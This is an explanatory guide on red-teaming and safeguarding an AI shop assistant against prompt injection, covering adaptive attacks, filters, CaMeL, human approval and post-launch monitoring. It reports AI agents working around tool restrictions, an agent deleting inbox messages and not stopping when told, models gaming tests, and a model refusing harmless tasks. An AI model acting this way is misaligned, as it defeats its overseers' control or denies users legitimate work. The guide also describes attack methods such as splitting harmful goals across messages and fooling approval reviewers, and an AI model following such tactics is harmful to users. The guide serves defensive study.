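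The average success rate was 57% with one try at each attack and 80% with 25. If each try had been an independent 57% chance, the probability of an attack failing all 25 times would have been less than one in a billion, and the success rate would have been almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore have failed almost every time, while others worked easily.

An average success rate does not show how much an attacker would gain by trying again. Suppose ten attacks have an average success rate of 10%. If each works 10% of the time, 25 tries at each will raise the rate to 93%. If one always works and nine never do, the rate will stay at 10% however many times the attacker tries. CAISI therefore advises looking at each task separately, and at the harm it would do. Stealing the files succeeded less often than most of the other tasks, but it would hurt the user far more than a stray email would.

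Attempts are also not independent when testers repeat themselves. If the shop's 300 attempts consist of ten tricks, each in 30 wordings, and the wording makes little difference, the test amounts to ten attempts. Even if all ten fail, about a quarter of similar tricks could still work. Outside the test, attackers learn from their failures, so a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. The shop can make repeated attempts harder by locking an account after five suspicious requests, because a thief would then need 20 accounts to make 100 attempts.

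### Attackers who adapt

CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks that comes with its own attacks. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know a system in detail.

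In a later evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. The hijacked DeepSeek models sometimes sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested 12 published defences. The original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that use extra wording to keep the model on the user's request let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but over 95% of the adapted ones. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected commands, the attack success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adapted ones. Against a defence that runs the agent twice and compares the results, the attack succeeded 76% of the time even without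 any knowledge of the method, and 95% with it.

On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human contestants succeeded in all of them. The human figure counts a case as broken if any one of more than 500 contestants succeeded, so it does not show that a typical person beats the software. Attack software has also improved since then. *PISmith* (2026) reports a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, in a test where every fixed attack failed.

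Most thieves probably wouldn't go to this much trouble for a £50 refund. *The Attacker Moves Second* assumed ample computing power because it tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. Its 96% is therefore a poor forecast of how often ordinary attacks will succeed, but it is good evidence that the original 2% was little guide to how often a determined attacker would. The paper adds that no such test can prove a defence robust; at most, it can "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

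Even an adaptive test can be too weak. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also attacked a version of Meta-SecAlign by automated search, with up to 248 tries per task, and succeeded on only 12.5% of tasks. But the same search succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks without the defence. Both the model that wrote the attacks and the model under attack were small. Read alone, this result would make Meta-SecAlign look far better than the other test does.

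### More attacks, weaker defence

He and colleagues also ran the experiment that Zorz reported, in which the small model Qwen3-4B was easier to hijack after training on PISmith's 7,132 attacks than on RL-Hammer's 4,282. The full study repeated this comparison across two models and two training methods, making four comparisons in all. One method, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attack. The other, imitation, trains it to copy the steps that an unattacked model took. The researchers then tested each trained model against three unfamiliar kinds of attack, one fixed and two that are repeatedly rewritten, and counted only the worst result. They also built a third tool, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward when an attack succeeds by a new technique.

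| Model and training | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | On RL-Hammer's attacks | On PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Only the first row has a large gap between PISmith's collection and RL-Hammer's. The other gaps are one or two tasks wide, and one of them favours PISmith. The two Llama-8B collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those rows hardly test whether a larger collection helps. Even a gap as wide as 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two copies were equally easy to hijack and the results were independent. It is safer to conclude that two-thirds more attacks brought no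 clear benefit.

He and his colleagues blame the tools' tendency to reword a few tricks. Once a tool succeeds by telling an agent that the user's task is already finished, for instance, it earns a reward each time it reuses the trick, which leaves little incentive to find another.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked, without details such as account numbers, and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques. They then scored how well these techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks, from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, PISmith's stopped improving early in the search, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. PIPETTE also found the most attacks on Qwen3-4B (8,299) and gave the best defence in every row of the table, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied.

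This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The collections differed in size and in how the tools sampled their attacks, and nobody had checked the language model's scores against human judgement. He and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

The sample was small because the two rewriting attacks could take almost 500 agent runs per task. All 40 tasks were known weak spots, so the rate of 19 in 40 is not an estimate of how often the model would fail in general.

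The study also shows that a low attack success rate is not enough by itself, because an agent that gives up easily is hard to hijack but not very useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B was hijacked in only six of the 40 tasks, but the training also cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40% to 15%. PIPETTE's own training method avoided this loss, and the Qwen3-4B model it produced completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

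### How results go out of date

As Pan and colleagues point out, test results apply only to the system as tested. A new model, a reworded instruction or an extra tool can make them out of date. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the contest's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Settings can also matter. The same attacks worked 30% of the time on the model Kimi K2 when it reasoned before answering, and 35% when it did not.

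The newer Gemini was safer, but an organisation cannot assume that its own updates will also make its system safer. If the shop lets its assistant change delivery addresses, an injected command that used to produce only a strange reply could now redirect a parcel. The shop should therefore rerun its old attacks and add new ones for whatever the change makes possible. Results also become outdated when the system stays the same, because attackers invent and share new methods.

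### Models that recognise a test

Some models' written reasoning includes remarks that they seem to be in a test. Treating a situation as a test can bias the result in either direction. A model may behave more carefully than it would with real customers, which makes the system look safer than it is. It may also treat the situation as unreal and take risks it would otherwise avoid. The contest offers some evidence for the second possibility, because the attack that worked in the most scenarios included a claim that the agents were inside a simulation. But the attack also included a fake control panel, so the simulation claim may not have been why it worked.

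Testers can remove obvious clues that a scenario is a test, such as customers called "Test User" and orders all placed in the same minute. Dziemian and colleagues based their coding scenarios on records of real coding sessions. If testers have access to the model's reasoning, they can also read it and report separately the cases that mention a test. Finding no such cases is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice the test, because a model can respond to a clue without writing about it. A better check is to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in a sample of real conversations after launch.

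Models can also cheat on a test, as CAISI has described in a separate write-up, so a person should read some of the records behind any automatic score.

### What a good report contains

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a test measures, stating the assumed attacker and reporting the judge's accuracy for each system. Based on this advice and the other studies, the shop's report could contain the following. The entries are invented.

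| The report should state | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| The exact system and date | Model version, instructions, settings and tools as of 9 November |
| Who attacked, with what knowledge and effort | Two testers, five days each, able to see tool calls |
| What counted as success | Another customer's address appears in a reply |
| Attempts and techniques | 300 attempts: 12 techniques, 25 wordings of each |
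| Results for each task, with their uncertainty | No successes; the true rate could be 1% if all attempts were independent, or 22% of similar techniques if wording made no difference |
| How the judge worked, and its errors | A program searched every reply for the invented addresses; a person read 50 replies and agreed each time |
| Effect on honest users | 48 of 50 ordinary requests succeeded |
| What the test left out, and when to repeat it | No attacks through uploaded images; repeat after any change to the model, instructions or tools |

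The report should also give the attack success rate for one try and for many, as *PISmith* does for one and ten. With these entries, the shop can tell its directors that two informed testers spent a week trying to get a customer's address and failed, but not that the assistant will never disclose one.

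## Which safeguards are used, and how well do they hold?

A clean test result usually reflects several safeguards at once and seldom shows which of them stopped the attack. The shop needs to know, because some safeguards only make an attack less likely to succeed, while others limit the damage when it does. A customer's request goes through the login page and its limits, then the system instructions, the model's own training, the filters, the limits on each tool and, for some actions, approval by an employee.

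### Identity checks and rate limits

An identity check ties an account to a person or organisation. It mainly discourages misuse, because a banned user can't easily sign up again. It also lets a provider give some users more access than others. The provider may learn more from who is asking than from the request, since code that breaks into a computer is useful to both a hired tester and a thief. Anthropic runs a verification programme for security professionals, whose work its filters would otherwise often block. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and vouch for their own security controls. The programme has had three tiers of access since October 2026.

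It is hard to measure how much misuse identity checks prevent, because nobody can count the people who gave up when asked to verify themselves. The checks also do little against someone with a stolen account, and users lose some privacy. Techzine reports that Anthropic may store a scan of the user's identity document, a photo or video of the user, and measurements of their face.

A company that cannot check who its users are may also have to shut out legitimate ones. On 12 June 2026, a US government order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. An online shop needs a much simpler check, since a login and an emailed code are usually enough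 to link a conversation to one customer's orders.

Rate limits restrict how often someone can try. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, cutting the number of attempts from 100 to ten lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 10%. However, a thief can get round a limit by using more accounts, and a strict limit will sometimes lock out an honest customer who has several parcels to ask about.

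### System instructions and trained refusal

System instructions take almost no effort to write, and they prevent many ordinary mistakes, such as an assistant giving medical advice when it should only discuss orders. Designers also use wording to defend against prompt injection, for example by marking text from outside sources or repeating the user's task after it. But these measures all depend on the model following the wording, and *The Attacker Moves Second* found that attacks adapted to such defences usually get past them.

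Instructions can also fail without an attacker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Pan and colleagues advise treating an agent as an untrusted program and restricting its authority, however carefully its instructions are written.

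Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore commands in documents. Training covers more situations than any list of instructions, but its effect varies greatly between models. In a 2025 Anthropic test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without other safeguards blocked only 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts.

Newer models resist planted commands much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic paid for the test, but Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and that tuning probably did not favour Claude. A shop that rents its model can't retrain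 it, so choosing the model is one of its main security decisions.

Training can also make a model refuse too much. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from the AgentDojo injection tests. They suspect that the model associated the tasks with attacks. If so, it might refuse less often in ordinary use.

### Input and output filters

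A filter is a separate classifier, often a smaller model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic trains its filters, called constitutional classifiers, on example conversations generated from written rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

An earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers checked questions and answers separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a forbidden question through harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that reads each answer together with the question. A probe first scores the main model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe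 and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they are less likely to fail together than two similar classifiers.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found one attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the questions, which is how the researchers define a serious weakness, and none that worked on all eight.

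Testers had found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At that rate, they would have expected to find about four in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is therefore probably stronger, but one test is not enough to be sure. Experts outside the paid testing programme, using automated tools, also found universal attacks on an intermediate version.

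The new filter adds 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation did. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025.

A provider can catch more attacks if it accepts blocking more honest requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with an unusually wide "safety margin", so its filters also blocked requests that were probably harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" switched the user to a weaker model. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained filter had cut such switches for biology questions by about 85%. It still blocked advanced work on viruses, poisons and the design of molecules, which many honest scientists do.

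The same trade-off appeared after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic trained a replacement that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but flags more routine programming. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

A filter also covers only what its makers built it to cover. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. The shop can't assume a strong filter from its provider will detect a customer claiming a refund for a coat he has kept.

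### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a shop has a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks. If its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary conversations, it will flag 95 attacks and about 5,000 ordinary conversations.

| | Attacks | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
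| Flagged | 95 | About 5,000 |
| Let through | 5 | About 994,900 |

The filter raises about 5,100 alarms, of which 95 are real, or slightly under 2%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + ordinary conversations flagged)

A better catch rate would hardly change this share, because catching all 100 attacks would add only five real alarms. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.05% would leave about 600 alarms, 16% of them real. At two minutes per alarm, an employee would need 20 hours to review them instead of 170.

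The shop could instead pass the 5,100 alarms to a second filter. If that filter keeps 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 140 remain, and 90 of them are real. This saves employees' time, but ten attacks now get through instead of five.

As with CVs flagged for hidden text, the harm from a false alarm depends on how the organisation responds. Closing accounts automatically would punish about 5,000 innocent people, but asking everyone flagged to log in again would delay each of them by only a few seconds and might still stop a thief who lacks the password.

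### Narrow permissions and fixed rules

Permissions set which tools the assistant can use and what it can use them on. A fixed rule is a check that ordinary software makes before an action goes ahead, whatever the model has produced. The shop could let the assistant open only the logged-in customer's orders, and have the payment software refuse any refund that exceeds £50 or lacks a warehouse scan. Such limits protect against malfunctions and gaming as well as attacks, because the software blocks a forbidden request whatever caused it.

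*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against planted commands. An attacking model rewrote each command over six rounds, learning only whether the attack had worked. The table shows results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.

| Defence | How it works | Adapted attacks that succeed | Loss of usefulness |
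|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.4% | |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 28.0% | A quarter to a half of completed tasks |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 15.4% | A quarter to a half of completed tasks |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls to those the task needs | 7.7% | At most 7 percentage points |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls, and a model screens instructions | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |

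PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, so a team that tested it only with those attacks would have thought it perfect. Both filters also removed harmless text that the agents needed. Restricting the agents' actions gave better protection and interfered less with their work.

The gap was widest for vague requests. When the user specified the whole task, such as changing an address to a stated one, 17.3% of attacks got past PIGuard, compared with 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a web page listed. In a list of tasks, a planted command can look like an ordinary item, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions can miss it. No more than 11% of attacks succeeded against Progent or DRIFT for any kind of request. The shop can therefore reduce its risk without new software if its staff give agents specific tasks.

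Permissions offer little protection when people set them too broadly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email at all, a planted command can make it send private data in a plausible message. People also widen permissions to avoid interruptions. Anthropic found that almost half of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written standing permissions for system commands. Nearly all of those permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

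Writing the right rule can be difficult too. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that adapted attacks had a 0% success rate against a defence based on task rules, but the researchers supplied rules that they knew to be correct. Yan had a language model sort 100 unfamiliar tools by what they do, so that software could apply rules such as "ask before deleting". The model agreed with human judges on the main action for 90% of the tools. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult, but if a model mislabels a deletion tool, the software may not ask before deleting.

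The remaining drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new ability. At the shop, a customer has to wait for an employee if the warehouse never scanned their parcel.

### CaMeL: separating trusted from untrusted text

A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The best-known version is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to summarise this week's reviews and email the summary to Priya, a colleague. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

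1. A planning model sees the manager's request but none of the reviews. It writes a short program: fetch the reviews, have them summarised, email the result to Priya.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the reviews.
3. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the reviews and writes the summary.
4. The software records where each piece of data came from, checks any rules about who may receive it, and sends the email.

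If one of the reviews contains a command to email the customer list to a stranger, the second model can't send anything even if it tries to follow the command, and the planning model finished the program without seeing the review. The planted text can therefore do no worse than spoil the summary. A filter or a better-trained model would make the agent less likely to follow the command, but neither can guarantee that it won't.

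Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap in this protection when agents give one another work. They built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. The first read a database of job applicants, the second coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The researchers planted a command in the database to email the data to an outside address, and a user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, with the command inside it, into its instructions to the third agent. The third agent's planning model treated those instructions as trusted, so the agent sent the data to the outside address as well as to the colleague.

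Multi-CaMeL, a proposed safeguard, gives each agent two channels, one for instructions and one for data that its planning model cannot read. The software rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. Its developers tried 949 attacks on each of five models.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
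| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agents became much less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. Much of the difficulty arises because the planning model has to write its program without seeing the data. If the manager asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planning model can't write the program because it isn't allowed to read the list.

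Going by these figures alone, a shop that uses GPT-5.5 would lose useful work by adding CaMeL, and the attacks it would stop already fail. But the tests used fixed attacks, and people who adapt their attacks have broken every leading model in large contests. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. That guarantee is probably worth the lost work for an agent that moves money or handles private records, but not for one that drafts product descriptions.

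The guarantee also has limits. Untrusted text can't add a step to the program, but it can influence a choice that the program already contains. If the plan is to pay a refund when the receipt shows that the coat has come back, the forged receipt from the shop's own test would still meet that condition, though the payment software's rule about the warehouse scan would stop the refund. CaMeL also treats whoever makes the request as trusted, so it offers no protection when a customer haggles for a discount. Finally, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without rules about who may receive which data. Those rules would keep private details out of an otherwise legitimate email.

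### Why people approve the wrong things

Organisations often rely on a person to catch what other safeguards miss. The system pauses before a risky action, describes it and waits for approval. In principle, this can stop any kind of failure, because a person may notice something that no rule covers. But Microsoft's testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control.

Testers got around human approval by wearing reviewers down with requests or by splitting a harmful job into steps that each looked harmless. In some systems the model decided when to ask for approval, and the testers influenced that decision. In several tests, planted text led to serious harm, such as data theft, without the system asking anyone for approval.

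Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, which is more informative because it suggests that they read plans more closely than the later commands in a long series.

In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task. Partway through, the firm replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

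The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for careful teams. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. But the decline over a session fits older studies of browser warnings, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it.

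Asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit, and a dangerous action gets through.

Many people turn off an agent's requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the system approved actions automatically, in some cases because the user had switched to a mode that never asks. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people, of whom 13 used "Always Allow" just to make requests go away and only three read the requests carefully.

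Over-reliance makes this worse, because a person who has watched an agent do well has less reason to check it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong, so an easier display does not always solve the problem.

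### Making approval more reliable

Fewer approval requests leave people more attention for each one, but this helps only if people are still asked about the actions that need review. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background handled a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. Another set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for the group asked about every action.

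The rules themselves did little harm. People chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The shop would do better to settle clear cases in advance, by forbidding some actions and allowing harmless ones without a request.

Software can also reuse an approval within fixed bounds. In *Options, Not Clicks*, this let 41.9% of tool calls proceed without a new request. An automatic check can handle routine actions, but Anthropic's missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Limiting the number of requests helps against an attacker who floods the reviewer. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), limits cut the success rate of flooding from 100% to roughly 50%.

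To get *better descriptions* in approval requests, Microsoft advises building them from the actual tool call, because a planted command can influence the wording if the agent writes its own request. Even an accurate description of one step may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user may not notice that the file contains the full invoices.

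They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
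| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the advantage of the last display over the log is less certain, because a gap of that size could arise by chance. Participants took at least twice as long with either display as with the short description, and found both more tiring. Even with the best display, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees one dangerous request in a thousand would probably do worse.

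Microsoft also recommends splitting an action that bundles several steps before anyone approves it. This prevents an agent from hiding a payment inside a larger job. Showing the combined effect as well lets the approver see what a series of small steps adds up to.

*Stricter review of irreversible actions* focuses people's attention where a mistake would do the most harm. The shop could let the assistant look up orders without approval. It could also let the assistant refund up to £50 without approval after a warehouse scan, because the shop holds the money for 24 hours and can cancel the payment. One employee would approve larger refunds, and above £500 a second employee would check the order record without seeing the first one's decision. Fixed software should decide when approval is needed, so that nobody can talk the assistant out of asking for it. The shop can also use Anthropic's method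 of occasionally inserting a harmless test request that reviewers should reject, to check whether they are still reading the requests.

### Matching safeguards to failures

For each serious failure mode, the shop needs one safeguard to prevent it and another to limit the damage if prevention fails. The two should not depend on the same model or record. The table gives possible entries for the shop, and its last column is the *residual risk*, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

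| Failure mode | What prevents it | What limits the damage | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant states the wrong returns period | Software shows the current policy beside the answer | The shop honours the answer | Customers who give up a return they were entitled to |
| A customer talks it into a discount | The ordering system accepts only the shop's own codes | A cap on every discount | An honest customer who believed the offer |
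| A fraudster has it write messages in the shop's name | Trained refusal and an output filter | A limit on messages per account | Slow misuse that looks like ordinary questions |
| A planted review gets it to reveal someone's order | It can open only the logged-in customer's orders | Replies never include a full address | A fault in the login check |
| A forged receipt brings a refund | The payment software requires a warehouse scan | The £50 limit and the 24-hour hold | A scanned parcel with no coat in it |
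| An employee approves a false refund | Few requests, built from the payment record | A second check above £500 | Two employees misled by the same wrong record |

Filters and trained refusal are the main safeguards only in the third row, because misuse often consists of text alone and there may be no tool to restrict. Where the harm requires an action, a permission or fixed rule usually protects more reliably, and the shop can add filters so that fewer attempts reach it.

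The shop should put a number on the residual risk where it can:

residual risk = attempts × chance that every safeguard fails × loss each time

Suppose 40 customers a month send back a parcel without the coat. Employees open each parcel during the 24-hour hold and catch 90% of the false returns. The other four succeed at £50 each, so the expected loss is £200 a month. If the 90% comes from a trial in which employees caught 45 of 50 test parcels, the true catch rate could be as low as 78%, which would raise the expected loss to £440 a month.

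The shop's written statement should give both the expected loss and the worst case, with the evidence for each. If the daily refund limit of £6,000 works, the worst case is a loss of £6,000 a day until somebody notices. The statement should also list what nobody has tested, such as whether the limit still applies after the payment software restarts. A named manager then accepts the risk until a set date, or until the shop changes the model, its tools or the refund rules. If no manager is willing to sign, the shop can lower the limit or stop the assistant from issuing refunds.

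## How are failures noticed, stopped and learned from after launch?

Much of the shop's statement of residual risk is guesswork until real customers use the assistant. After launch, the shop can check its guesses against records of what happened, and employees can use the same records to notice a failure in time to limit it.

### What to record

A log should let someone reconstruct an event months later. Pan and colleagues want it to link each task to the system's exact configuration, the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions the software checked, any human intervention and the effects outside the system. The shop's entry for one refund might look like this.

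| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and version | 9 November, 14:02; versions of the model, instructions and tools |
| Request | A customer wants her money back for a coat |
| Documents read | Order record; uploaded receipt, with its file number |
| Tool called | "Issue a refund", £45 |
| Permission checked | Allowed: under £50, with a warehouse scan |
| Approval | None needed |
| Effect | Software held the £45 for 24 hours, then paid it |

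If an employee finds planted text in a receipt, she can search for every other conversation in which the assistant read that file. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend recording the rule that authorised each action. This helps an investigator tell whether the rule was too permissive or the software failed to apply it. The payment software should write the entry, because a model can misreport its own work. The software should also log the requests it blocks.

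### Signals of gaming, misuse and attack

Few signals have only one explanation, so the table includes an innocent one for each.

| In the log | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of new accounts ask for refunds just under £50 | Gaming, or fraud by people who have learned the limit | A £49 shirt that shrinks in the wash |
| One account has the assistant write hundreds of similar messages in the shop's name | Misuse by a fraudster | An employee testing the assistant |
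| The assistant reads a review, then calls a tool that the customer's question did not require | Indirect prompt injection | A vague question |
| Refunds rise but returned parcels do not | An attack or a malfunction | A broken scanner at the warehouse |
| The software blocks an action, and the assistant tries another route to the same result | An attack, or an agent working around a rule | A sensible retry after a network fault |

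The last signal appears in several real cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In other cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A request for a shortened link looks ordinary unless the log also contains the earlier refusal.

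### When every step looks ordinary

Suppose a thief has a customer's password. On Monday he asks the shop's AI assistant to change the phone number on the account, and on Tuesday he asks it to change the delivery address. On Wednesday he reports that a coat never arrived and asks for a replacement. The shop gets requests like these every day, so checking each one separately would find nothing wrong. But after all three, the shop sends the thief a free coat, and its text message about the delivery goes to his phone.

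Kasneci and Kasneci cite tests in which attackers split a harmful goal across several harmless-looking messages and used the model's refusals as hints about what to try next. Their paper draws together other people's research and does not estimate how common such failures are in real use.

Pan and colleagues recommend backing up fixed rules with a monitor that compares the whole sequence with the task the user authorised. Studies they cite suggest that this combination lets an organisation reverse a failure quickly, but working out from the log what went wrong, and where, remains difficult. The shop's monitor could flag any replacement request that closely follows a change of both phone number and address. People who have just moved house will also trigger it, so the shop should respond by calling the old number rather than closing the account.

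### What monitoring costs in privacy

To follow a customer from one conversation to the next, the shop has to keep a file on her. The file would contain her address, her purchases and anything she mentioned in passing, such as a medical reason for returning the coat. Employees could misuse it, or thieves could steal it. Reviews can also be very large. One investigation covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A similar search through customers' conversations would expose many private exchanges to software, and some to staff.

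Pan and colleagues accept that an organisation may protect sensitive content, as long as enough remains to reconstruct what happened. The shop could keep its refund log entries for a year and delete the text of conversations after 30 days. But Meta took 44 days to notice the Instagram takeovers, and by then a company with a 30-day limit would have lost the first two weeks of conversations. Keeping conversations longer is easier to justify when the assistant moved money or opened a personal record than when it answered questions about opening hours.

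### From the alarm to the retest

*Time to detect* is how long a failure goes on before a person or a monitoring program recognises it. *Time to contain* is how long it then takes to stop further harm. Losses continue for the two periods combined.

In the shop's worst-case scenario, strangers start using a published prompt at 6 pm on a Friday to get false refunds. If the shop has set its stopping conditions in advance, it might respond as follows.

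1. *Detect.* At 6:40 pm refunds reach the hourly limit of £1,000, which sets off an alarm.
2. *Contain.* The payment software suspends automatic refunds at once. The employee on duty checks that no more are going out.
3. *Withdraw permissions or shut down.* She removes the assistant's access to refunds. If it were disclosing addresses, she would switch it off completely.
4. *Undo.* She cancels the 20 false refunds, which are still within the 24-hour hold.
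5. *Inform.* She tells her manager, and the honest customers whose refunds will be late. After a leak of addresses, the people at risk would come first.
6. *Repair.* On Monday a developer copies the log, finds out why the prompt worked and has the payment software check each order itself.
7. *Retest.* Testers repeat the attack and some honest requests, and two people then agree to turn refunds back on.

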